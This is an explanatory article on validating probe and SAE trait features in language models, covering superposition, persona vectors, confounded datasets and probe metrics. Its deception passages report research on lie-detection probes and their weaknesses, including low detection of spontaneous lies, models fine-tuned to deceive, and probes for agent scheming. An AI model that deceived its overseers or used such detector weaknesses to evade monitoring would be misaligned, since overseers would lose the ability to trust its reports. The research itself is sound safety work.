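# Validating probe and sparse autoencoder features for traits in language model activations

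## Activations, features and the four claims made about a trait

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. As it processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, which interpretability researchers study to learn how the model arrives at its output. Some researchers look in these numbers for a pattern that represents a trait such as cooperation, altruism or self-interest, hoping to detect or change such tendencies directly. They mostly use two tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that predicts a property from the model's internal numbers. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels, that rewrites those numbers as a sum of a few components from a large learned set. Both tools readily find patterns that look like the trait, but it is hard to show that a pattern reflects the trait rather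 than a word, a prompt format or chance.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector for one token at one layer is called an activation. A 200-token prompt in a 32-layer model therefore produces 6,400 activations, and a researcher looking for a trait has to choose which of them to examine.

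In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, each layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. The update has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately.

stream after the layer = stream before the layer + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is a running total. At any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers up to that point have added, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. This matters for traits because early information can persist. An activation taken from the middle of the model on a sentence about a greedy landlord can still encode the word "greedy", the language of the text and the layout of the prompt, along with anything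 the model has computed about greed.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property that the model is supposed to represent, such as "this text is in French" or "this speaker is lying". The linear representation hypothesis holds that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. *Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) gives a compact version of the idea, in which an activation h is a weighted sum:

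h = b + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …

Here b is a constant, each v is the direction of one feature, and each α is the strength of that feature for the token. To measure a feature, a researcher projects h onto v by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. To strengthen the feature, the researcher adds a multiple of v to h.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. The first is an old result on word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". The second is that most of a network's computation is linear, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in a single step if the feature lies along a direction, but not otherwise.

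Barez and colleagues distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have linear representations, from a strong version, that all of them do. Successful probes and successful steering (adding a direction while the model writes) support the weak version. Known counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, count against the strong version. Researchers therefore cannot assume in advance that altruism has a linear representation. Even if a direction steers a behaviour, it may be only one of several ways in which the model represents that behaviour, as Barez and colleagues note for refusal.

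*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) splits the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the model builds its activations by adding up feature directions. Linear accessibility means that a linear probe can read each feature back. The probe's direction can differ from the direction the model adds. Suppose "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Projecting onto the cat direction picks up 0.6 for every unit of "happy", even with no cat in the text. A probe along (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". A researcher who trains a probe and then steers with its direction is assuming that the two directions are the same.

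### Three features in two dimensions

Most neurons, meaning single coordinates of an MLP's inner layer, do not stand for just one feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Such a neuron is called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite at right angles to one another.

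A case small enough to check by hand has three features and two dimensions. Call the features "money", "generosity" and "French", and space their directions evenly around a circle, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Elhage and colleagues show that this triangle is the best arrangement for three features that are equally important and equally rare. Projecting the activation onto each direction gives these readings:

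| Features present | Activation | Money reading | Generosity reading | French reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Money and generosity | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works in the first row, where setting negative readings to zero, as a common type of neuron does, leaves only "money". When two features are present, each reads at half strength. When all three are present, they cancel, and the activation is the same as for a text with none of them. Superposition is therefore useful only when features are sparse, that is, absent from most inputs. Elhage and colleagues saw this in small networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network represented only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, as two opposing pairs,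 and at 90% it represented all five, as a pentagon.

In the example, the first coordinate responds to all three features, and the second goes up for generosity and down for French, so neither represents a single feature. The first row also shows how a trait measurement can mislead. A text that only mentions money changes the generosity reading by −0.5, though nobody in it has been generous or mean. This unwanted overlap is called interference.

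Real models have far more room for features. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, though roughly with the square of the number active at once. It is less settled whether language models use that room. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can also arise when a model has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) nevertheless assume superposition and try to recover the separate directions. Each unit of an SAE is called a latent, and it is an estimate that may match no feature of the model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found such mismatches on artificial data with known true features.

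### Traits, topics, words and roles

A trait is a disposition that shows in behaviour across different situations. Selfishness as a trait is distinct from the word "selfish", the topic of selfishness, and a selfish role assigned by the prompt.

If a user asks a model for an essay on selfishness in Victorian novels, the essay will contain many words associated with selfishness, but it isn't evidence of how the model would divide a sum of money. If the prompt tells the model to play a selfish person and the model keeps everything, the behaviour is selfish, but the instruction explains it, and a different instruction would have produced a different division. If the prompt only states the rules of a game and the model still keeps the money, the behaviour is evidence of a disposition. Only this third case provides such evidence, and it is weak because the model has made one choice in one game.

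All three conversations might well activate the same direction. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported SAE latents for lying and power-seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet, and similarly warned that knowing about lies, being capable of lying and actually lying are different things. Roles are especially easy to mistake for traits because models follow them readily. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away 46.4% of its money on average under a neutral prompt, and 22.1% when the prompt cast it as selfish.

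### Two games

Those figures come from the Dictator Game, a standard experiment in economics. One player, the dictator, receives 100 units of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous stranger. The stranger has no say and cannot retaliate, so, as *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025) points out, the gift cannot be a strategic move. A purely self-interested player would give nothing, and economists therefore commonly use the size of the gift to measure altruism. But *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists fairness norms and concern for self-image alongside altruism as possible motives, and a model trained on thousands of descriptions of the game may just reproduce the usual answer.

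The Prisoner's Dilemma adds a second decision-maker. Two players choose at the same moment, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. A typical set of payoffs, with the row player's listed first, is:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by defecting whatever the other player does. Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But both players earn more if they both cooperate (3 each) than if they both defect (1 each). A player who cares only about its own payoff will defect in a single round, but may cooperate over repeated rounds to keep the other player cooperating. Cooperation and altruism are therefore different traits, and a feature for one is not necessarily a feature for the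 other.

### Four claims about a trait feature

A team that says it has found a model's "selfishness feature" could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The first claim is that selfishness is *decodable*, meaning that a classifier can predict it from the activations. For example, a probe might separate selfish replies from generous ones with 95% accuracy on held-out examples, yet also classify "Please keep the receipt" as selfish. This could happen if nearly all the selfish replies in the training set contained the word "keep" and the probe had learned to detect that word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the general problem that a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which label.

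A feature is *specific* if it responds to the trait and not to confounds, which are properties that vary along with the trait, such as vocabulary, length or format. Suppose the team fixes its data until the direction responds to selfish conduct in any wording, but not to receipts or essays on Victorian novels. They then delete the direction from the activations while the model plays the Dictator Game, and the amounts it gives do not change. The model represents selfishness, perhaps to understand stories, but does not rely on that direction when it divides money.

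This gap occurs in trained models too. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read nesting depth from the residual stream, with a correlation of 0.67 between predicted and true depth on the harder versions of the task. Removing the depth directions did not reduce the models' accuracy, whereas blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced it by about 97 percentage points. The networks had only two layers, and other interventions in the paper suggest that depth information does help to steer attention, so it is safer to conclude that the information was not needed in the residual stream than that it was never used. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports a milder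 gap in a full-size model, Qwen3 14B, where directions that recovered a word's parent category had only weak control over which word the model predicted.

A feature is *used* if changing it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose the team finds another direction that is just as specific, and adding it cuts the average gift in the Dictator Game from 45 units to 10. Adding it has no effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma or when the model shares out credit for a joint project. The team therefore controls only a habit of dividing money. Zhang and colleagues raise this concern, noting that a model may make an altruistic choice either because it has learned a broad pattern of social decision-making or because it responds to cues peculiar to one game.

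The last claim is that the feature is *general*, meaning that it holds in situations that were not used to find it. Showing this does not prove the other three claims. For example, a direction that makes the model write smaller numbers would shrink gifts in the Dictator Game, contributions to a common fund and offers in a negotiation. It would transfer almost perfectly across these situations but have nothing to do with selfishness.

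The usual mistake is to treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another. Words such as "feature" make this easy because researchers define them differently. Barez and colleagues adopt a definition in which a feature must be causally relevant to the model's behaviour, whereas Garg and colleagues define it as a property of the text that exists independently of any model. Saying "we found a selfishness feature" therefore asserts that the model uses the feature only under the first definition.

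The closest thing to a count of such mismatches is a study of how claims are worded. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, compared what 185 claims in 50 interpretability papers appeared to assert with what the methods could establish. In 53.5% of the claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. One typical case was a probing result reported with the verb "encodes". A language model did the initial coding, and a more lenient scoring rule lowers the figure to 47%. Joshi and colleagues warn against taking it as a sign that the findings are unreliable. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers in more depth. Five treated a good score on some validation measure as support for a causal claim without stating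 the assumptions that would connect the two. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the share is weak evidence about the field as a whole.

With traits, the mismatch often arises when the text is collected, before anyone trains a probe. The quickest way to get selfish text is to tell a model to be selfish, but a feature found in that text may represent the instruction rather than selfishness.

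## Collecting text that shows a trait, and labelling it

Researchers need labelled examples of selfish and unselfish text both to train a linear probe for selfishness and to find which of a sparse autoencoder's thousands of latents responds to it. Faults in those examples, such as the word "keep" appearing in nearly all the selfish replies, therefore affect both methods.

### Ways of obtaining examples

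The simplest design is the contrast pair, two inputs meant to differ only in the trait. Zhang and colleagues wrote pairs of Dictator Game prompts that differ in one word, which casts the model as either generous or selfish. Compared with the neutral prompt, the generous one raised the average gift by less than three percentage points, to 49.1%, while the selfish one more than halved it. The pairs therefore mostly contrast ordinary behaviour with instructed selfishness.

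Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, swapped single words in film reviews, so that a film was "great", "okay" or "awful". They accepted that a few such examples might also differ in other ways, but expected that only the intended contrast would fit the labels across a large and varied set. That is reasonable for accidental differences, such as the film's title, which average out, but not for a difference that recurs in every pair. If one prompt in every pair contains "selfish" and the other contains "generous", adding more pairs does not separate the trait from the word.

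Researchers can also give the model opposing system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and collect its responses. This produces plenty of fluent text, but the two sets of responses differ in tone and length as well as in the instruction.

A researcher can label text by the choice the model makes in a game. The prompt states the rules, and the researcher counts a gift below 20 units as selfish and one above 40 as generous. But a model that usually gives about half will produce few selfish examples, and the label can be read from the numbers in its answers.

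For open-ended text, many researchers use a judge, a second language model that rates each response for the trait, usually from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, kept a pair of responses only if the judge gave the one meant to be altruistic at least 50 and the other less than 50. This removes responses in which the model didn't follow its instruction, but it makes the selection depend on how the judge rates altruism.

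Finally, researchers can fine-tune a model (train it further) until it shows the trait with no instruction in the prompt. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to assume that the user is a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. Such a model uses feminine endings when it translates a sentence into French, even though nothing in the prompt calls for them.

### The persona-vector pipeline

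Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) combined opposing instructions with a judge in *Persona Vectors*, a method for turning a description of a trait into a direction. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the process is automatic and needs only the description as input. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, reran it on the open model OLMo-3-7B, and their settings show what each step involves:

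1. The researcher describes the trait. For "evil", the description is actively seeking to harm, manipulate or cause suffering to people.
2. A language model helps to turn the description into five pairs of opposing instructions and a set of questions that do not mention the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues used 20 questions, which makes 100 combinations of instruction and question. One question concerned a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash.
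3. The model answers under both kinds of instruction. A judge rates every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards those that fail on either.
4. The researcher averages the residual-stream activations at one layer over the tokens of each response, and subtracts the average for the trait-suppressing instructions from the average for the trait-eliciting ones. The result is the persona vector.
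5. To validate the vector, the researcher adds it to the activations while the model answers 20 new questions without the instruction, and the judge rates the answers.

Averaging activations over the response tokens alone does not remove the instruction's influence, because attention carries information from the prompt into every token that follows.

Chen and colleagues extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts). Adding a vector brought out the trait, and subtracting it suppressed the trait. They also studied how fine-tuning on narrow tasks can change a model's character in unrelated conversations. For instance, training a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in general. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the persona vectors predicted these shifts and could be used to control them. This is better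 evidence than steering alone, because a vector found in instructed text also tracked a trait the model had acquired from training data.

The rerun supports the steering result. Without steering, OLMo-3-7B scored 1.5 out of 100 for evil on questions about a character called Alex. Adding the evil vector raised the score by 11.2 points, and by 21.5 points when the test used dialogues. Vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour still steered the finished assistant when they were taken from unfinished versions of the model, some from very early in training.

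Moskvoretskii and colleagues also found that the vector depends on the kind of text it is extracted from. They extracted "evil" vectors from descriptions of a character, from dialogues and from short stories. Each vector also made the model more evil in the other two formats, but the cosine similarity between any two was below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so the vectors share something, but much of each is specific to its format. The vectors also produced different kinds of evil, and the dialogue vector, for example, rarely produced sadism.

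Part of what the vectors share may be a theatrical style. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared persona vectors with the directions learned by a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that is trained on two models at once. One direction for elaborate, dramatic prose was among the ten closest to the evil vector and the ten closest to the hallucination vector. All the similarities were below 0.4, so this is only a hint, but it fits the idea that telling a model to be evil also makes its writing more theatrical.

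A single trait name can also cover several different behaviors. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and that probes transferred well within a cluster but poorly between clusters. A researcher who pools such datasets under one label may get a direction that fits neither cluster.

### Instructed and spontaneous traits

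A persona vector comes from a model that is following an instruction, but the traits that worry people are those a model shows without being told to. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared spontaneous and instructed deception in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a fact, and the user then asked about it. In the instructed dataset, the prompt also told the model to be honest, to invent something or to leave something out. In the spontaneous dataset, the scenario only gave the model a reason to mislead.

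The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for invention and 0.44 for omission, against about 0.01 for random directions. A probe trained on spontaneous deception reached 98% accuracy on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at best 89% on spontaneous deception, compared with 93% for a probe trained on spontaneous examples. These figures average the accuracy on honest and on deceptive responses. The gap widened when the probe also had to classify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous inventions and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

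Luikham also labelled the two datasets differently, taking the instructed labels from the prompt and the spontaneous ones from a judge, and suggests that this may explain some of the asymmetry. A label taken from the prompt is wrong whenever the model doesn't follow the instruction. That was probably uncommon here, since the judge gave the model average scores of 93 for invention and 80 for omission when the prompt asked for them. But even when the labels are correct, they match the instructions exactly, so a probe can learn to detect either the trait or the instruction.

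*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a far larger gap. A probe separated instructed lies from truthful responses with an AUC between 0.90 and 1.00. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen truthful response, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For spontaneous lies, the AUC fell to between 0.53 and 0.72. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged 9% of spontaneous lies from an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% from a 70-billion-parameter model.

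Constructed examples do not always fail this way. *Telling FIBS* (2026) found that larger probes trained on more data generalised from a constructed set of falsehoods to scheming by AI agents in two test environments. Each dataset needs its own measurement of how well instructed text stands in for text that shows the trait spontaneously.

### Deception as the hard case

Deception is especially hard to label because the label depends on what the model believes and what it is trying to do. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) largely avoided this difficulty in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*. They placed each true scientific statement after two system prompts, one asking for honesty and one for dishonesty. They then cut off the end of each statement and trained a probe on the activations for the rest.

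Because this design uses the same statement in both classes, neither its words nor its length can reveal the label. But the model has not said anything false in either class, and the label records only which instruction preceded the statement. On a role-playing test, the probe reportedly caught 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code did not set the threshold as the paper described, and correcting this lowered the figure to 73.2%.

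In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested how much lie-detection probes depend on the prompt. They had three models answer factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona such as a flat-earther, and collected 8,916 responses. Every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true answer followed the assistant prompt, so the prompt alone revealed the label. For a second test, they placed both answers after the persona prompt. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUC of the Goldowsky-Dill probe fell from 0.86 to 0.44, which is worse than guessing. A probe that other researchers had trained on true and false answers to the same prompt fell only from 0.91 to 0.90.

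Sharing the prompt still left another confound, because a model that tells the truth is usually also following instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues separated the two with questions such as "What is 7+6?", together with an instruction to answer in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the instruction, while the false one, "[11]", followed it. On this test, the probe trained on shared prompts scored 0.03, ranking almost every pair the wrong way round. They then trained a new probe on data that included prompts demanding wrong answers. They inserted both the right and the wrong answer after each prompt, and labelled them by factual correctness. This probe reached 0.98 on the shared persona prompts. It also scored perfectly on the bracket test, as one would expect, since its training data was designed to break the link between telling the truth and following instructions.

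Von Klinski and colleagues count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant, so a flat-earther persona lies whenever it says the Earth is flat. A different definition would change thousands of labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the examples they need of strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something.

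Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice can mislead her without representing what she believes. To test whether it represents her beliefs, a researcher has to change the situation, for instance by making it clear that Alice already knows the answer, and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

Role-play also makes dishonesty hard to label. One prompt from the honesty benchmark MASK casts the model as a secret service agent whom the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, which the benchmark would count as dishonest, but it also described its own ramrod posture and steady voice, as if writing a scene, and writing a character's lie is not lying. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

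A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to convince the model otherwise. If the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, then "I am Qwen" is a sincere mistake.

The facts used to assign a label can also be wrong. One dataset labels an answer as a lie if the model answers a question correctly in a harmless context but wrongly when the user announces a harmful purpose. An error in the answer key can therefore cause a truthful answer to be labelled as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key, and it disagreed with the key in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled as honest.

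Models fine-tuned to deceive can lie without being instructed to, but they may not believe the opposite of what they say. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they did. One model, trained to think its user was a woman, assumed the user was a man in 23% of new situations. For their own models, Cooney and colleagues kept only training examples in which the written reasoning showed the hidden belief, then looked for its effects in unfamiliar tasks. After this training, their two base models acted on the trained gender in 60% and 78% of cases. On these fine-tuned models, the Goldowsky-Dill type of probe had a median accuracy of 52%, about the same as guessing, down from 85% on prompted lies. But checking for belief through written reasoning favours beliefs that appear there, and Smith and colleagues warn that it would miss deception that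 a model never puts into words.

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet test whether probes trained on simple lies also detect strategic ones. Self-interest is easier to label in one respect, because a game's payoffs show whom a choice favours, whatever the model believes. The doubts about reflexes and role-play remain, particularly because a model has no use for the money.

### Two contrast sets for self-interest

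A careless researcher might build a set from a hundred pairs like this one:

| Label | System prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | You are selfish. | I keep all 100. It's mine. |
| Unselfish | You are kind and generous. | I would love to share this with the other person, so I'll give them 50 and keep 50 for myself. |

A probe can predict the label from the system prompt alone, and also from the length of the response (6 words against 20), its warmth or the number 100. If the model ignores its instruction and shares the money, the example is still labelled "selfish". Because every example concerns the speaker's own money, the set cannot be used to distinguish a model acting selfishly from one reading about selfishness.

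In a better set, the payoffs determine the label. Each prompt offers two plans for dividing 100 points between the model and another player. The plans have arbitrary names, and the response only names one of them:

| Plan Teal | Plan Amber | Response | Self-interested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| You 80, other 20 | You 50, other 50 | I choose Teal. | Yes |
| You 80, other 20 | You 50, other 50 | I choose Amber. | No |
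| You 50, other 50 | You 80, other 20 | I choose Teal. | No |
| You 50, other 50 | You 80, other 20 | I choose Amber. | Yes |
| You 50, other 50 | You 20, other 80 | I choose Teal. | Yes |
| You 50, other 50 | You 20, other 80 | I choose Amber. | No |
| You 20, other 80 | You 50, other 50 | I choose Teal. | No |
| You 20, other 80 | You 50, other 50 | I choose Amber. | Yes |

Every response has three words, and each plan's name appears with "yes" as often as with "no". Without the last four rows, the selfish choice would always be the unequal one, and a probe could succeed by detecting inequality. Other scenarios should use different amounts so that a probe can't infer the answer from any single number.

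Two further changes control for the order of the options and for whose greed the text describes. The researcher lists Teal first in half of the prompts and Amber first in the other half, which turns 8 examples into 16. Each prompt then gets two versions, one saying that a third person, Dana, took the larger share of an earlier sum and one saying that she gave it away. That makes 32 examples, in which Dana's greed appears equally often with both labels, so a direction that responds to anybody's greed can no longer separate the classes. Work by Sun and Zhang gives some reason to expect models to treat their own traits and other people's separately. They built one vector for a model's own altruism and another for the altruism it expects from others, and the second had more effect on the model's predictions about other players.

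If the researcher inserts the responses, a probe may still learn to detect unlikely text, because a model that usually shares assigns a lower probability to the selfish response. As in the deception work, the remedy is to add prompts that tell the model to favour itself and an equal number that tell it to favour the other player, and to insert both responses after each prompt. Responses labelled "yes" then follow the instruction as often as those labelled "no", and the selfish response should be the more likely one about as often as the generous response is.

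But the model did not choose the inserted responses, so the researcher should also collect choices it makes without instructions about how to behave, label them by their payoffs and keep them for testing.

### Checks before training

The cheapest check is to hide the responses and try to predict the labels from the prompts. In the improved set this is impossible, because every prompt appears once with each label. In the careless set it works every time. (Text-only baselines, which come with probe training, extend the same idea to the responses.)

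When a judge model labels the responses, a second judge from another developer should rate them too. Moskvoretskii and colleagues repeated their vector extraction with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge instead of GPT-4.1-mini, and the two vectors for each trait had a cosine similarity of at least 0.93. The judges agreed less about the size of steering effects. Steering dialogues with the dialogue version of the evil vector raised the score by about 19 points when GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and by about 46 when DeepSeek was. Two judges can also make the same mistake, especially if they use the same description of the trait.

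People should therefore label a sample by hand, without seeing the judge's ratings. Luikham did this for 120 responses, chosen to cover a wide range of scores, and agreed with the judge on 85% of them for invention and 82% for omission. With a sample of that size, the 85% figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. In some of the disagreements, the judge had counted a response as an omission because it left out a detail that the user did not need.

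Raw agreement can flatter a judge when one label is much more common. Suppose that a person and a judge each call 80% of responses selfish, but do so at random. They will agree on 68% of them (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An observed agreement of 85% then gives a kappa of (0.85 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.53, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

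The researcher should also look for responses in which what the model says conflicts with what it does. Sun and Zhang steered a model towards forgiveness and had it play a game in which it could send money to a partner who had previously betrayed it. As the steering grew stronger, the judge rated the responses as more forgiving, but the model's choices became less forgiving. It sent small sums, around $30, and described them as a careful way of rebuilding confidence. These responses would have received opposite labels depending on whether the researcher used the judge's ratings or the payments.

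For a trait defined by behaviour, the label should depend on the payoff the model chooses. Researchers can also write responses in which the stated motive conflicts with the choice. If Teal gives the model 80 points and Amber gives it 50, one response might be "I want to be fair to everyone, so I choose Teal" and another "I only care about myself, so I choose Amber". A probe that classifies the first response as generous and the second as selfish has learned to detect the stated motive instead of the behaviour.

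## Training a linear probe and checking what it learned

Training a linear probe on labelled responses takes minutes. Finding out what the probe has learned takes much longer.

### The procedure

A typical run has seven steps:

1. Choose which layers to read. Researchers commonly train a separate probe at each one.
2. Choose which tokens to read, such as the last token of the prompt or every token of the response.
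3. If there are several tokens, average (pool) their activations, so that each example becomes one vector x.
4. Standardise each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, both computed on the training examples alone.
5. Fit a direction w and a constant b, so that the score w · x + b is high for examples with the trait and low for the others.
6. Set a threshold above which the probe reports the trait.
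7. Score the probe once on examples that played no part in the earlier steps.

The token position affects what the probe can detect. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied simple true and false statements and read the activation at each statement's final full stop. They found this position by swapping activations between true and false versions of a statement and seeing which swaps changed whether the model labelled it true or false. When they read the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

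For a self-interest probe, the right token position depends on who wrote the response. If the researcher inserted it, every prompt appears with both labels, so the activations have to come from the response. If the model made its own choice, the activations can come from the end of the prompt, before any wording in the answer could reveal the label.

Trying many layers makes a lucky result more likely. On 100 test examples, a worthless probe scores 50%, give or take about five percentage points, and the best of 29 independent worthless probes would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the real inflation is smaller, but the researcher should still choose the layer without looking at the test set. Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, did this with probes for ten emotions in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They used cross-validation,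 splitting the training set into five parts, training on four, scoring the probe on the fifth, and repeating this until each part had been left out once. Layer 11 had the highest accuracy, 65.6%, and then scored 63.6% on 800 new descriptions. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probed for information about who wrote a text, avoided the choice when comparing models by always reporting the layer two thirds of the way through.

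### Two ways to fit the direction

Logistic regression turns the score into a probability and looks for the w and b that make the training labels most probable:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

minimise −Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

Here y is 1 for an example with the trait and 0 for one without, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The last term, called regularisation, penalises large weights. Without it, if some direction separates the training examples perfectly, training can always improve the fit by making w longer, so the weights grow without limit. The researcher picks the strength of the penalty, λ, by cross-validation.

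If the penalty is instead on the absolute size of the weights, many of them become exactly zero. Bollepally and colleagues tried both penalties. Their sparse probe had 63.4% of its weights at zero and still reached 60.9% accuracy, which suggests that many coordinates carry overlapping information about emotion.

The other common method needs no optimisation. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts:

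w = μ₊ − μ₋

A persona vector is the difference between mean activations with and without a trait. Training a linear probe gives the same direction when the activation coordinates vary equally and independently within each class, but the two directions can differ when the coordinates are correlated.

In the earlier example, "cat" lies along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). Suppose that a quarter of the texts contain neither feature, a quarter only "happy", a quarter only "cat" and a quarter both. The texts with "cat" average (1.3, 0.4) and those without it average (0.3, 0.4), so the difference of means is (1, 0), the direction that the model adds for "cat". Logistic regression with a very weak penalty approaches the direction (1, −0.75), which tilts away from the true direction to cancel the interference from "happy". Marks and Tegmark describe this tilt as a weakness of logistic regression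 when the aim is to find the model's own direction. A researcher who only wants to classify texts can produce a similar tilt by multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together within each class. This method is called linear discriminant analysis.

The difference of means changes if the other feature is correlated with the label. For example, if "happy" appears in 80% of the texts with cats and 20% of those without, it becomes (1.36, 0.48), which is partly a happiness direction. Logistic regression can still find (1, −0.75), as long as the data include enough happy texts without cats and sad texts with cats. If the two features always occur together, neither method can separate them.

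Marks and Tegmark found that the two methods were about equally accurate on their statements, but that intervening with the difference of means changed the model's answers more. A probe's accuracy alone does not show which features affect the model's answers. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) found little overlap between the features a truth probe weighted most and the features the model's answers were most sensitive to.

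### Accuracy and ROC AUC

Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe classifies correctly at its threshold. Suppose three selfish responses score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three unselfish ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe gets four of the six right, an accuracy of 67%.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of selfish responses that the probe correctly flags against the share of unselfish responses that it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the pairwise measure already used for the lie detectors. In the example, the selfish response scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs of a selfish and an unselfish response, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

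The AUC does not depend on the threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing probes, but it does not show whether a threshold still works on new data. If every score rises by 0.4 on a new set of prompts, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but all six responses now exceed the 0.5 threshold and accuracy falls to 50%. Accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. If 90% of responses are unselfish, a probe that gives every response the same "unselfish" score is 90% accurate but has an AUC of 0.5.

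For monitoring, researchers often set the threshold so that the probe flags a fixed share of ordinary responses, such as 1%. Even 1% can be too many when the trait is rare. If one response in 1,000 is selfish and the probe catches 90% of the selfish responses, 100,000 responses produce 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones.

### Fitting random labels

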